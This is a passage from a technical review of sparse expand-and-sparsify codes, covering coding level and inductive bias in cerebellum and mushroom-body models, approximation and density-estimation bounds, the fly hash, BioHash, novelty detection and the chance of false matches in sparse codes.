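In the first task, the network learned 1,000 random patterns of 50 variables, each with a random label of +1 or −1, and then classified noisy versions of them. The error was lowest at a coding level below 0.1, and this held across different numbers of patterns, noise levels and numbers of variables.

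The second task required a continuous output. Xie and colleagues drew target functions from a Gaussian process, which generates random functions with a chosen length scale, roughly the distance the input must move before the output changes much. The network was trained on 30 examples of a function of three variables and had to predict its value elsewhere. A sparse code was best for functions that varied quickly, while a much denser code was best for those that varied slowly. The difference was largest when there were few training examples.

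### Slow and fast waves

The reason for this difference is the network's inductive bias, which is its tendency to learn some functions from fewer examples than others. Both teams use results from the theory of kernel regression to calculate it. Any target function is a sum of components that are specific to the kernel, and each component has an eigenvalue λ. On average over training sets, the readout recovers a share

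λ / (λ + κ)

of each component. The number κ is the same for all components and falls as the number of examples P grows. For a readout fitted without a penalty on its weights, the shares add up to P. A change to the code that helps the readout learn some components must therefore make others harder.

A small example shows how f enters. Let the input be a point on a circle, and let each unit be active over an arc that covers a fraction f of the circle. The components are then waves with n = 0, 1, 2, … complete cycles around the circle, and their eigenvalues are

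λ_n = [sin(πnf) / (πn)]², with λ₀ = f².

Solving for κ with ten training examples gives these shares:

| Cycles around the circle | Share recovered at f = 0.1 | Share recovered at f = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 94% |
| 2 | 65% | 84% |
| 3 | 61% | 20% |
| 4 | 55% | 34% |

The denser code recovers the slow waves much better and the faster ones worse. A unit active over 30% of the circle covers nearly a full cycle of the three-cycle wave, so the peaks and troughs within its arc almost cancel. A unit active over 10% covers less than a third of a cycle, so its activity still indicates which part of the wave the input is on.

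With more input variables, the waves become spherical harmonics, the equivalent functions on a sphere. Xie and colleagues found the same pattern for these functions. Raising f, which makes the code denser, increased the eigenvalues of the slow functions relative to those of the fast ones. Random labels change abruptly between neighbouring patterns, so most of the error comes from fast components, and sparse codes do best. A smooth function consists mainly of slow components, whose relative eigenvalues are larger in denser codes. Dimension alone cannot explain these results, because a sparser code has a higher dimension whether or not the task benefits from it.

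### Particular circuits

Xie and colleagues then modelled four tasks that animals perform.

- A model cerebellum learned to predict the position of the hand of a two-joint arm 0.2 seconds ahead, from the joint angles, their speeds and the torques. The best coding level was substantially higher than for random categories.
- A model mushroom body learned to sort odours into attractive and aversive ones. The best coding level was below 0.1, in line with the 5–10% of Kenyon cells that respond to an odour.
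- Weakly electric fish have a cerebellum-like structure that learns to cancel the sensations caused by the fish's own electric discharge. Performance levelled off at fairly high coding levels, close to the level that the researchers estimated from the properties of the real cells.
- The vestibulo-ocular reflex turns the eyes against the movement of the head. The required output has a sharp bend, and both sparse and dense codes could learn it.

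With the total number of connections fixed, a small number of inputs per granule cell was best for every length scale tested, so the wiring did not need to change with the task. A large expansion still helped when there were enough training examples. Few inputs per cell worked well only if each mossy fibre carried a mixture of the underlying variables. When each fibre carried just one variable, many granule cells received nearly the same signal, and performance dropped sharply.

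If the theory is right, a brain could use the same circuit for different tasks by adjusting only the coding level, for example through Golgi cells. Xie and colleagues cite work in mice by Fleming and colleagues (2022), who found that blocking Golgi cell inhibition made granule cell activity denser and impaired eyeblink conditioning, which is consistent with the theory. They also found that responses to sensory stimuli were sparse once they accounted for movement, so the same cells may be densely active during movement and sparsely active during sensation. The theory also predicts that making the code sparser would impair smooth motor learning, but this has not been tested.

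The recordings are also hard to compare directly with the theory. More cells fire at least once in a longer time window, so the measured coding level depends on the window, and the right window depends on how long a Purkinje cell integrates its input. The theory assumes an infinitely wide layer, inputs spread evenly over all directions, and a single threshold in place of real Golgi cells. It shows that dense activity is compatible with the classical account, but not that granule cell activity is dense for the reason it proposes.

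Results from machine learning loosely fit the distinction. Asghari and colleagues compared a trained sparse layer with a dense ReLU layer on 48 regression tasks, where the output is a number. They measured R², the share of the variation in the output that a model explains. With at most a tenth of its units active, the sparse layer trailed by a median of 0.044 at m = d and 0.032 at m = 2d. The gap was reliably small only from m = 16d, compared with m = 2d in classification. Keeping only the positions of the winners lowered R² at every width but made little difference in classification. The tuning procedure chose the densest level allowed, 10%, in about half of the classification runs and 59–69% of the regression runs. This evidence is weak because accuracy and R² are different scales and the input weights in these layers were trained.

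### What the approximation theorems guarantee

The theory of inductive bias concerns what a readout learns from a limited number of examples, not what it could represent with the right weights. In *Expressivity of expand-and-sparsify representations*, Dasgupta and Tosh construct such weights explicitly. Each unit's weight is the average value of the target function over the inputs that activate it, and the output is the mean weight of the k active units.

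If the regions are small, every input that activates a unit has nearly the same target value, and the output is accurate. Suppose that the function changes by at most L times the distance between two inputs. For random weights, inputs of length one and the k-winner rule, the largest error is at most

C_d × L × (4k/m)^(1/(d−1)),

where C_d depends only on d, provided that k is at least of the order of d log m. The error can therefore be as small as desired if m is large enough, and a simple Hebbian rule can learn the weights. The method closely resembles nearest-neighbour prediction, with the random weight vectors in place of stored examples.

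Because of the exponent 1/(d−1), halving the bound with k fixed takes 2^(d−1) times as many units, which is 512 times as many for d = 10 and about 560 trillion times as many for d = 50. Asghari and colleagues point out that if k grows in proportion to m, the bound does not shrink as the layer widens. With 50 inputs, lowering f from 0.05 to 0.01 reduces the factor (4k/m)^(1/(d−1)) only from 0.97 to 0.94. These are upper limits for one particular readout, and trained weights may do much better.

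The bound always improves as the code gets sparser, yet dense codes have an advantage for smooth functions. The results differ because they assume different amounts of data. The construction uses the exact average of the target over each region, as if the readout had been trained on unlimited examples, so smaller regions can only help. With 30 examples, many small regions contain none, and the readout has to generalise from neighbouring regions.

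### Data on a low-dimensional surface

Real inputs often vary in far fewer ways than they have coordinates. If inputs with d = 50 lie on a five-dimensional curved surface, the required width would ideally depend on the 5 rather than the 50. Dasgupta and Tosh showed that this holds for some sparsification rules but not others.

Their counterexample places all the inputs on a circle inside the d-dimensional sphere and keeps one winner. Random weight vectors are spread over the whole sphere, so few lie very near the circle, and only the units with those weights ever win. The number of such units grows roughly as m^(1/(d−1)), so with d = 10, a layer 1,000 times as wide has only about twice as many of them. Apart from a logarithmic factor, the error falls no faster as the layer widens than it would for inputs spread over the whole sphere.

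One remedy is to give each unit its own threshold, set so that the unit is active for a fraction k/m of the inputs that occur, which leaves no unit idle. For data on a surface with d₀ dimensions, the error is then at most proportional to (k/m)^(1/d₀). With d₀ = 5, halving this bound takes 32 times as many units, however large d is. But some inputs might now activate no unit. Preventing this requires k to grow with log m, and k may have to be very large when d is large. Thresholds that adjust to each cell's average activity, like those in Krüppel and Tetzlaff's network, would roughly implement this rule.

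The other remedy keeps the k-winner rule but draws the weight vectors from the same surface as the data. The exponent in the bound is then 1/d₀, with no dependence on d, and k can be as small as desired. Asghari and colleagues tested a version of this by using randomly chosen training inputs as weight vectors. Fully trained weights were more accurate by a median of 0.65 to 1.68 points across all widths. They beat random weights by more than this in narrow layers but by almost nothing in very wide ones, so copied inputs appear to be more accurate than random weights in narrow layers and less accurate in very wide ones. A wide enough layer has more weight vectors than there are distinct training inputs to copy.

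### Estimating densities from the code

A sparse code can also support density estimation, a task without labels that involves estimating how common inputs are in each region of the input space. Sinha and Tosh proved in 2026 that a simple weighted sum of the expanded code estimates density about as well as any method can.

Let q_j be the fraction of n sample inputs that activate unit j. The estimate for an input x is

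density(x) = m / (k² S) × (sum of q_j over the k units that x activates),

where S is the surface area of the sphere on which the inputs lie. Each unit's region covers about k/m of the sphere, so dividing q_j by that area gives the average density within the region, and averaging over k units gives the estimate. The network only has to count how often each unit has been active.

The error depends on the smoothness β of the density. A density with β = 1 changes at most in proportion to distance, while a smaller β allows more abrupt changes. With about as many units as samples, the largest error shrinks as

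(log n / n)^(β/(2β + d − 1)),

and Sinha and Tosh proved that no estimator can have a faster rate for all such densities. The rate is slow in many dimensions. With β = 1 and ignoring the logarithm, halving the error takes 16 times as many samples when d = 3 and about 2,000 times as many when d = 10.

The best number of active units grows roughly as m^(2β/(2β + d − 1)). For m = 10,000 and d = 3, this is about 100 units when β = 1 and about 20 when β = 0.5, leaving out constants and logarithms. A smoother target again favours a denser code, because averaging over larger regions reduces sampling noise and adds little error when the density barely changes within them.

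Their second result concerns the peaks of the density. If the density has a single peak, the sample with the highest estimated density locates it with an error of about n^(−1/(d+3)), which is also the best possible rate up to logarithmic factors. A longer procedure finds several peaks if regions of low density separate them.

The simulations were small, with two or three input dimensions and a mixture of two bell-shaped clusters. For broad clusters, a moderately expanded code matched the standard nearest-neighbour and kernel estimators. Sharper clusters needed a larger expansion, especially in three dimensions. Because the code uses random weights with a k-winner rule, the guarantee does not improve when the data lie on a low-dimensional surface within the sphere.

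### Few inputs per unit

The synaptic degree c, the number of inputs each unit receives, also adds an inductive bias. *Additive function approximation in the brain* (Harris, 2019) shows that when these inputs are chosen at random, the kernel is an average of smaller kernels, one for each possible group of c inputs. The readout can then learn only sums of terms that each depend on at most c inputs, which statisticians call an additive model of order c.

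With c = 1, each unit receives a single input, so the output is a sum of separate functions, f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …. Such a sum cannot solve exclusive-or, however many units there are. The outputs for (1, −1) and (−1, 1) add up to f₁(1) + f₂(−1) + f₁(−1) + f₂(1), and the outputs for (1, 1) and (−1, −1) add up to the same total, so the first two can't both lie above a threshold while the other two lie below it. With c = 2, the task becomes solvable. Granule cells have about four inputs each, which allows interactions among up to four mossy fibres.

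Restricting a model to an additive form saves examples when the true function has the same form. For moderately smooth functions of 50 inputs, the general bounds that Harris cites imply that halving the error could take about 12,000 times as many examples, compared with four times as many for an additive model of order four. These figures compare only how quickly the error shrinks, because the constant in front of the additive bound also grows steeply with the order.

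Harris varied c in networks learning a function of 16 inputs that combined a linear part with three products of degree three. With fewer than about 250 examples, units with one input had the lowest error, although they could not represent the products. Units with three inputs were best between about 250 and 400 examples, and beyond that all the networks with three or more inputs per unit performed about equally. A small c is therefore most useful when data are scarce.

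#### Stability to a few corrupted inputs

Giving each unit few inputs also limits the damage from a faulty input. If each unit reads c of the d inputs, one wrong input reaches only a fraction c/d of the units, so the codes with and without the fault are close. The readout's output can change by at most the distance between these two codes times the length of the readout's weight vector. Harris concludes that such networks resist outliers and adversarial attacks that alter only a few inputs.

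To test this, Harris generated outputs as a weighted sum of the inputs, then replaced a random 3% of the input values with noise six times as large as the normal signal. On new data, ordinary linear regression explained 45% of the variation in the output. The kernel for c = 1 explained 61%, while a standard regression method designed to resist outliers explained 39%. Removing the outliers before fitting a linear model worked best, explaining 69%.

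The protection depends on the noise affecting only a few inputs. Harris found that making the 3% of corrupted values larger barely distorted the kernel, but corrupting a larger share amplified the noise. When every input carries a little Gaussian noise, c does not affect how much the random expansion amplifies it.

Harris did not study sparse activity, and a k-winner rule could undo much of the protection. In the fly, one channel reaches about 280 of the 2,000 Kenyon cells if each cell has seven inputs. An abnormally strong signal in that channel would push these cells to the top of the ranking. They could then fill all of the roughly 100 winning places, which would silence the cells that the channel doesn't reach. Limiting the strength of each input before the expansion, or giving each unit its own threshold, should reduce this problem.

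### Non-random wiring

The same theory can explain what an animal might gain from non-random wiring, such as the convergence of food-odour inputs that Zheng and colleagues found in the fly. Work on the mouse cerebellum has also found signs of structured wiring. Dorrell and Latham calculated how two non-random wiring patterns change the inductive bias of a network with three inputs.

In the first pattern, expanded units connect more strongly or more often to one input than to the others. This has the same effect as stretching the input space along that input before a random expansion. Two points that differ in this direction then get less similar codes, and the readout needs fewer examples to learn functions that depend on that input.

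In the second pattern, two inputs form a group, and a unit strongly connected to one tends to be strongly connected to the other. If the correlation between these weights is ρ, the input space stretches by a factor of √(1 + ρ) along the sum of the two inputs and shrinks to √(1 − ρ) of its original size along their difference. At ρ = 0.5, the factors are 1.22 and 0.71. The scaling makes functions of the group's total activity easier to learn and functions that depend on how activity is divided within the group harder to learn.

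If this applies to the fly, the food-odour group should help it learn that food odours in general are good or bad, but make it harder to tell one from another. That would be consistent with the earlier simulations in which structured wiring usually made odour discrimination worse. Dorrell and Latham obtained the first result with Gaussian weights and ReLU units, then found broadly the same biases numerically with sparse connections and only the top 10% of units active.

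In the simulations of Xie and colleagues, sparser codes favour less smooth functions. Dorrell and Latham write the opposite in their discussion, but this error does not affect their results on wiring, which compare networks with the same sparsification rule.

The calculation uses three inputs, far fewer than the fly's 50 channels, and the biases are hard to picture or interpret in 50 dimensions. It also cannot show that flies need to learn the functions their wiring favours. Experimenters can already change the number of Kenyon cells and how many inputs each receives, but a direct test would require changing which inputs tend to connect to the same cell.

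## The fly hash

The more alike two inputs are, the more their expanded codes overlap. A readout relies on this overlap to generalise, and a computer can use it to find similar items in a large collection by comparing their codes directly. Dasgupta, Stevens and Navlakha (2017), in *A neural algorithm for a fundamental computing problem*, used this principle in a search method called FlyHash, or the fly hash, which is based on the fly's olfactory circuit.

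### Similarity search

A similarity search takes a query, such as an image, and returns the items in a database that resemble it most. The computer describes each item by a list of d numbers and treats two items as similar when the distance between their lists is small. Comparing the query with every item gives an exact answer but takes too long for billions of images. With 10 or 20 numbers per item, a program can divide the space into regions and search only the nearest ones, but this stops working when items have hundreds of numbers. Most applications therefore accept approximate matches if the search is fast.

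Hashing replaces each item with a short code. An ordinary hash function scatters items at random, so two nearly identical pictures get unrelated codes. Locality-sensitive hashing (LSH) instead gives similar items similar codes. In *Improving Similarity Search with High-dimensional Locality-sensitive Hashing*, Sharma and Navlakha (2018) define LSH as hashing in which the probability that two items receive the same hash value equals their similarity, on a scale from 0 to 1.

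The classical method draws a random Gaussian weight for each of an item's d numbers, computes the weighted sum and keeps only its sign, as one bit. Two items at an angle θ get the same bit with probability 1 − θ/180°, which is 90% at 18° and 50% at 90°. After k such draws, the number of differing bits gives an estimate of the angle.

Another version keeps the k sums as real numbers and uses the distance between two lists of sums to estimate the distance between the items. The typical error in the estimated squared distance is √(2/k) times the true value, which is 71% for k = 4 and 7% for k = 400, so very short Gaussian codes give poor estimates of similarity.

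### The algorithm

The fly hash has three steps.

1. Subtract the item's mean from each of its d numbers. This stands in for the antennal lobe, which keeps the average activity about the same at all odour concentrations.
2. Compute m sums, each over a random tenth of the inputs. All the weights are 0 or 1.
3. Keep the k largest sums. The winning units form the item's tag.

In a small example, each item has five numbers, each of ten units adds up a different pair of them, and the hash keeps the three units with the largest sums.

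| Item | Inputs | After centring | Winning pairs (sums) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9, 1, 5, 3, 2 | 5, −3, 1, −1, −2 | 1+3 (6), 1+4 (4), 1+5 (3) |
| B | 8, 2, 6, 1, 3 | 4, −2, 2, −3, −1 | 1+3 (6), 1+5 (3), 1+2 (2) |
| C | 1, 8, 3, 2, 6 | −3, 4, −1, −2, 2 | 2+5 (6), 2+3 (3), 2+4 (2) |

A and B are 2.8 apart and share two of their three winners, while A and C are 11.6 apart and share none. Centring matters only when some units have more inputs than others. Here they all have the same number, so it lowers every sum equally.

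The fly hash expands the input, whereas Gaussian hashing usually compresses it. Sparse weights limit the computation this expansion requires. A Gaussian projection takes 2d operations (d multiplications and d additions), while a sum over a tenth of the inputs takes 0.1d additions. The fly hash can therefore compute 20 sums with the same number of operations as one Gaussian projection.

### The original results

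Dasgupta and colleagues tested the method on three standard datasets of 10,000 items each: SIFT (128 numbers describing parts of images), GloVe (300 numbers per word) and MNIST (the 784 pixels of handwritten digits). For each of 1,000 queries, they compared the 200 true nearest neighbours with the ranked list found from the tags. They scored the results by mean average precision, which is higher when the true neighbours appear near the top of that list.

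Replacing the Gaussian weights with sparse binary ones did not lower the score. The gain came from the choice of winners. With m = 20k units, the hash requires as much arithmetic as k Gaussian projections. At that size, keeping four random units on SIFT scored 17.7%, while keeping the four winners scored 32.4%. Which units win depends on all m projections, whereas a randomly chosen unit gives the result of only one.

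They then widened the layer to m = 10d. On MNIST with k = 4, the fly hash scored 44.8% and Gaussian hashing 16.0%. The advantage was largest for the shortest codes. However, the two methods no longer used the same amount of arithmetic. In *A Connectome Test of the Fly Hashing Algorithm*, Senge (2026) calculates that the fly hash used about 98 times as many operations as four Gaussian projections.

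### From tags to a working search

Good tags can be used to rank candidates well, but a fast search also needs to avoid ranking the whole database. Gaussian hashing does this by putting items with the same code into one bin and searching only the query's bin and its neighbours. Sharma and Navlakha found that fly tags are too varied for this kind of binning. With k = 16 and m = 320, a million SIFT items produced about 860,000 different tags, compared with about 40,000 different codes for 16 Gaussian sign bits.

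The solution is to derive a second, short code from the same sums by splitting the m units into k blocks and recording whether each block's average is positive. The short code selects the bins, and the long code ranks the candidates.

DenseFly, a dense variant of the fly hash, marks every unit with a positive sum instead of the top k. On GloVe with m = 1,280, its score (the area under the precision-recall curve) was 0.395, against 0.212 for the fly hash with 64 winners and 0.106 for 64 Gaussian sign bits. In a full search, DenseFly came close to the accuracy of Gaussian hashing with four tables in 40–67% of the query time. Low-computation sparse projections are therefore useful for search even without the winner-take-all step. That step shortens the code, since listing the positions of 64 winners among 1,280 units takes about 660 bits, while the dense code takes 1,280.

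#### Stability under small changes

Sharma and Navlakha also proved that a small enough change to the input leaves the fly tag exactly as it was. Let β be the gap between the weakest winner and the strongest loser, and let each unit sum c inputs. A change of length ε moves any sum by at most √c × ε, so the winners stay the same as long as

ε < β / (2√c).

In a wide layer this guarantee covers only very small changes to the input, because many sums lie close to the cut-off. With 2,000 units, 100 winners and six independent inputs per unit, the typical gap at the cut-off is about 0.005 standard deviations of the drive, and the guarantee covers changes of up to about 0.03% of the input's length. Larger changes replace the winners one by one, as expected from the noise amplification that Babadi and Sompolinsky found for random weights. A search can tolerate many of these replacements, because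 the noisy copy only has to share more winners with the original than other items do.

#### Preprocessing and storage

Kleyko and Rachkovskij (2025), in *On Design Choices in Similarity-Preserving Sparse Randomized Embeddings*, showed on the same three datasets that details of the set-up also affect the results. Every binary tag has exactly k active units, so the overlap between two tags reflects the angle between the items rather than the distance between them, and the search ranks items of different lengths wrongly by distance. Centring each feature over the whole dataset and scaling every item to the same length gave the best results for binary tags on all three datasets.

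On the word vectors, giving every unit exactly the same number of inputs worked much better than giving units the same number on average. The preprocessing had made all inputs non-negative, so when the number varied, units with extra inputs probably won for almost every word.

Kleyko and Rachkovskij also counted the bits needed to store a tag. A list of k positions among m units takes k × log₂(m) bits, which is about 25 bits for four winners among 80 units. If the layer consists of k blocks with one winner each, only the position within each block needs to be stored, which takes k × log₂(m/k) bits, or about 17. At the same k, the block code did slightly worse than the ordinary tag, because two strong units in one block cannot both win. When they used the saved bits to add more blocks, the block code did better on every dataset.

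### BioHash: learning the weights

Random weights can at best preserve the distances already present in the input. BioHash, introduced by Ryali, Hopfield and colleagues (2020) in *Bio-Inspired Hashing for Unsupervised Similarity Search*, instead learns its weights from unlabeled data.

In its simplest form, the learning rule changes only the unit with the largest drive. If that unit has weights w and the input is x, the change is proportional to

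x − (w·x) w.

The second term keeps the weights at length one. For example, if w = (1, 0) and x = (0.8, 0.6), then w·x is 0.8 and the change points along (0, 0.6). Adding a tenth of this vector to w turns the weights about 3° towards the input, which is 37° away. In this form, the rule is an online version of spherical k-means, a standard method that groups inputs by direction and moves each cluster centre towards the inputs assigned to it.

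The full rule also pushes the weights of one lower-ranked unit away from the input, which improved the results. The rule is local because each weight change depends only on the input, the unit's own weights and drive, and its rank, which inhibition between units could determine.

Each unit's learned weights act as a reference point. These points gather where inputs are common but also spread out, because each input pulls only one of them towards itself. An input's tag lists the k reference points closest to it. Krüppel and Tetzlaff's network found clusters in a similar way, and its learned weights reduced the noise that random weights amplified.

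Ryali and colleagues scored their searches by whether the returned images had the same label as the query, not by distance between pixels, so their scores are not comparable with the 2017 figures. The table gives the mean average precision on MNIST in per cent. The learned dense code uses the same rule with only k units and keeps the sign of each drive.

| k | Gaussian hashing | Fly hash, random weights | Learned dense code | BioHash |
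|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12.5 | 18.9 | 25.9 | 44.4 |
| 4 | 13.8 | 20.0 | 29.8 | 49.3 |
| 8 | 18.1 | 24.2 | 28.2 | 53.4 |
| 16 | 20.3 | 26.3 | 31.7 | 54.9 |
| 32 | 26.2 | 32.3 | 36.5 | 55.5 |

Learning more than doubled the score for k from 2 to 16, and BioHash barely improved beyond k = 16. The learned dense code scored far lower than BioHash, so learning alone does not explain BioHash's scores.

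On the colour photographs of CIFAR-10, BioHash improved modestly on the fly hash's random weights when the input was raw pixels, scoring 21.6% against 16.5% at k = 4 and 24.0% against 21.4% at k = 32. The gain was much larger when the input came from a deep network trained to recognise images. With that input, BioHash reached 59.7% at k = 4, while the fly hash reached 33.0% at k = 4 and only 54.7% at k = 64. Learned reference points seem to help most when the input already groups similar objects together.

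These layers were much larger than k but often smaller than the input. Ryali and colleagues fixed the coding level at 5% for MNIST, so the layer had 80 units at k = 4 and 640 at k = 32, both fewer than the 784 pixels. The random fly hash had 7,840 units and still scored much lower. BioHash's results are therefore better evidence for sparse winners and fitted weights than for expansion beyond d. The best coding level was 5% on MNIST and about 0.25% on CIFAR-10. Ryali and colleagues lowered the coding level by widening the layer at a fixed k, so the effects of sparseness and width are hard to separate.

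### Other uses of the tag

#### Novelty detection

A Bloom filter is a compact record of which items a program has already processed. It starts as a row of ones, and each stored item sets a few positions to zero. An item is certainly new if any of its positions still holds a one. If all of them are zero, it has probably been stored before.

In *A neural data structure for novelty detection*, Dasgupta, Sheehan and colleagues (2018) proposed that a mushroom body output neuron works like such a filter. The neuron receives input from about 350 Kenyon cells, and an odour activates about 20 of them. Each odour weakens the synapses of the cells it activates, so a familiar odour drives the neuron less. In the model, synaptic weights start at one, and an odour sets the weights of its active cells to zero. An odour's novelty is the fraction of its active cells whose weights are still one. If an odour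 activates three cells, one of which an earlier odour also activated, its novelty is 2/3.

An ordinary Bloom filter would treat a slightly changed version of a familiar odour as completely new, but the fly version gives it a low novelty score. With random Gaussian weights, a coding level of 0.05 and noise that flips 5% of the input entries, the noise formula for the clustered model implies that the noisy copy shares about 64% of its active units with the original. Its novelty is therefore about 0.36, compared with about 0.95 for an unrelated odour.

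The filter also fills up as it stores more odours. After 20 unrelated odours, each activating 20 of 350 cells, only about 31% of the weights are still one, so even a new odour would score about 0.31. The model can restore capacity by letting the weights of inactive cells slowly recover, but this also makes old odours novel again.

In recordings from flies that had smelled two odours, the output neuron's response to the second odour fell as the predicted overlap between the two tags rose (correlation −0.94). The distance between the raw receptor responses predicted the recordings almost as well (0.91), and there were few odour pairs, so this result does not establish that the sparse tag is necessary. *A neural theory for counting memories* extends the approach to counting how often an item, or a noisy version of it, has occurred.

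#### Words

*Can a Fruit Fly Learn Word Embeddings?* (Liang, Ryali and colleagues, 2021) trained a BioHash-like network on ordinary text. Its input marks a word and the words around it, and the learning rule gives extra weight to rare words. The network has two inputs for every word in the vocabulary, far more than its 400 units.

Liang and colleagues compared how similar the codes for pairs of words were with human ratings of the words' similarity. With 51 active units, the rank correlation on the WS353 list was 0.64, the same as for GloVe vectors of 300 real numbers, but on the MEN list it was 0.57, compared with 0.70 for GloVe. The word2vec vectors did better than the fly network on all six lists. With only four active units, the fly network scored higher than all the binary versions of GloVe and word2vec on two lists and lower than at least one of them on the other four.

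By contrast, in *Sparse Lifting of Dense Vectors*, Li and Hao (2019) expanded existing word vectors from 300 numbers to 1,000 units, of which about 20 were active. They chose the codes to preserve the similarities between words.

#### Classification

The novelty filter can also be used as a classifier that needs only one pass through the data. Each class has its own filter, and a new item is assigned to the class whose filter gives it the lowest novelty score. Filters with binary weights saturate quickly. If each item activates 5% of the units, the chance that 400 unrelated items leave a given weight unchanged is about one in a billion.

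Senge therefore used a graded version, in which a weight falls in proportion to how many stored items activated its unit. With 4,000 stored MNIST digits, each reduced to about 50 numbers, it classified 70% of new digits correctly. In a novelty test with five familiar and five new digits, it ranked a new digit above a familiar one 74% of the time, where chance is 50%. On odour mixtures, the figure was only 56%.

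### A direct test of noise

Dekoninck Bruhin and Davies (2022), in *Bioinspired random projections for robust, sparse classification*, tested whether random projections and a top-k rule make a classifier more robust. They used a linear support vector machine, a maximum-margin readout that tolerates some errors, to sort 1,000 music clips into ten genres from 433 features per clip. Most of the projection weights were zero, and a few were +1 or −1. The top-k rule kept the sums with the largest absolute values.

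Without added noise, the classifier was about 77% accurate. Projecting to 2,000 units and keeping the top 200 left accuracy above 75%. Widening the layer from 433 to 2,833 units without a top-k rule made almost no difference. Accuracy eventually fell as fewer units were kept active. An ordinary random projection down to k numbers did about as well as expanding and keeping the top k.

They then added Gaussian noise to the features. Without the top-k rule, the projection to 2,000 units was consistently a few percentage points more accurate than the raw features, but adding the rule removed the gain.

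Without the top-k rule, the projection is linear, so it could not have made any new classes separable. Its small gain may come from how it changes the classifier's penalty on large weights. The worse result with the top-k rule fits the theory that a random sparse code amplifies noise, although the test covered only one set of music features.

### The fly's real wiring

The 2017 algorithm assumed random wiring because nobody had mapped all the real connections. Senge tested this assumption with four maps of the adult fly brain that together cover seven hemispheres. Each hemisphere has 1,761 to 2,406 Kenyon cells, with an average of 5.0 to 6.1 inputs per cell.

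Senge repeated the original experiments with random wiring and added a fourth dataset of simulated odour mixtures. The main pattern held. On MNIST with k = 4, the fly hash scored 3.1 times as high as four real-valued Gaussian projections. Its advantage shrank as k grew, and on odours and word vectors the Gaussian codes overtook the fly hash at k ≈ 8 to 16. Senge's scores did not exactly match the published ones, partly because the 2017 paper gave no formula for its score. One plausible formula gave 0.159 for Gaussian hashing on MNIST, close to the published 0.160, but 0.365 for the fly hash instead of 0.448.

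Senge then replaced the random matrix with the measured one. The control networks kept the number of inputs to every Kenyon cell and the number of Kenyon cells reached by every glomerulus, and randomised everything else. Over 168 combinations of hemisphere, dataset and k, the real wiring scored slightly lower, with a median difference of −1.6%, and was below the control average in 134 of them. The combinations are not independent, since they come from four animals. The small deficit on odours nearly vanished when Senge filled in unmeasured receptor responses with estimates instead of zeros. The safest conclusion is that the specific pairing of glomeruli gives no advantage in this task, as Therianos found for the dimension of the larval code.

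A separate set of controls changed how evenly the connections were spread while keeping their total fixed. In the real wiring, some glomeruli reach far more Kenyon cells than others. In one hemisphere, DC1 reaches 473 cells and the average glomerulus about 195. Making every glomerulus reach the same number of Kenyon cells raised the average score in all seven hemispheres, by 3.9% to 6.4%. Making every Kenyon cell receive the same number of inputs lowered it in all seven, by 1.1% to 4.2%.

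The first result does not improve the standard fly hash because its random matrix is already nearly even. Kleyko and Rachkovskij had used a genetic algorithm to search for a better uneven distribution and found no noticeable gain.

The unevenness is similar across animals, with a median correlation of 0.86, so it probably has a function or a common developmental cause. Food-related glomeruli are among those that reach the most cells. Under Dorrell and Latham's theory, favouring these glomeruli could help a fly learn about food odours even if it makes general similarity search worse, but Senge did not test that with the model.

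### Per active unit, per stored bit, per operation

Whether the fly hash is better than Gaussian hashing depends on which resource the comparison holds equal. The clearest example is Senge's odour test, which used 4,000 odour mixtures and scored how well each code found the ten nearest neighbours. The table compares the fly hash with sign bits from Gaussian projections and gives the number of bits in parentheses.

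| Active Kenyon cells (k) | Fly hash | k sign bits | Equal storage | Equal operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.197 | 0.019 | 0.264 (72) | 0.305 (102) |
| 32 | 0.353 | 0.151 | 0.394 (229) | 0.305 (102) |
| 92 | 0.406 | 0.296 | 0.454 (523) | 0.305 (102) |

The fly hash does better when each active unit is counted as one bit. With k = 92, which is 5% of the Kenyon cells, it scored 0.406, against 0.296 for 92 sign bits. But a winner's position among nearly 1,900 units contains much more information than one bit, so this comparison allows the fly hash more storage.

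At equal storage, sign codes scored higher than the fly hash, 0.454 against 0.406. The comparison uses the storage figure most favourable to the fly hash, because the 523 bits in the table are the theoretical minimum for recording which 92 of the cells are active. A plain list of positions would take about 1,000 bits.

The ranking can change when the Gaussian codes store real numbers. Recording the four winners among the 7,840 units used for MNIST takes about 52 bits, whereas four 32-bit numbers take 128, so in the original comparison the fly hash scored higher with less storage. The ranking can also change when the weights are learned. On MNIST, BioHash with k = 2 scored 44.4% with 12 bits, while the best competing method reached 45.4% with 16 bits.

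At equal numbers of operations, the comparison depends on how much of each projection the Gaussian codes keep. On odours, the fly's connections require as many additions as 102 Gaussian projections. With one bit kept per projection, those 102 projections scored 0.305, well below the fly hash at k = 92 but above it at k = 8 and 16. With real values, the Gaussian projections outperformed the fly hash on all four datasets and at every input size that Senge tried.

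That last comparison matches arithmetic but not storage. On MNIST, equal arithmetic allows about 390 Gaussian projections, which take about 12,500 bits as 32-bit numbers, roughly 240 times as many as the four winners take. On the odours, 102 real numbers are more than the original input contains, so a search could compare the inputs directly without hashing.

None of these budgets includes the operations needed to pick the winners or compare the codes. On an ordinary processor, 523 sign bits fit into nine 64-bit words, which a program can compare in a few instructions. Matching two lists of 92 positions takes up to 184 steps. The fly hash is more attractive where each active unit uses a lot of energy, as a spike does in a neuron. Senge suggests that the same may be true of chips with brain-like spiking circuits, but did not measure their energy use.

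## Networks trained with k-winner layers

A sparse expansion with random weights tends to amplify noise, but training adapts the weights to the data, so a trained network with a k-winner rule may tolerate noise better. Ahmad and Scheinkman (2019) ran the main early test of this idea in *How Can We Be So Dense?*, beginning with a counting argument about sparse codes.

### The chance of a false match

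Suppose a unit stores one code and responds to any code that shares at least t active units with it. Lowering t lets the unit recognise noisy copies that have lost more of their active units, but it also causes more false matches with unrelated codes. Ahmad and Scheinkman calculated how often these false matches happen.

Let both codes have k of m units active, so that there are (m choose k) possible codes. A code that shares exactly b units with the stored one takes b of its active units from the stored code's k active units, which allows (k choose b) combinations. Its other k − b active units come from the m − k units that are silent in the stored code, which allows (m−k choose k−b) combinations. The chance that a random code matches is therefore

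P(match) = Σ (k choose b) × (m−k choose k−b) / (m choose k), summed over b from t to k.

With 20 units, four of them active, and t = 2, 720 codes share two active units with the stored one, 64 share three and one shares all four. Together they make up 16% of the 4,845 possible codes. With 200 units, the proportion falls to 0.18%. The table sets t to half of k in every row, so a copy that has lost half of its active units still matches.

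| Units (m) | Active units (k) | Match threshold (t) | Chance of a false match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4 | 2 | 16% |
| 200 | 4 | 2 | 0.18% |
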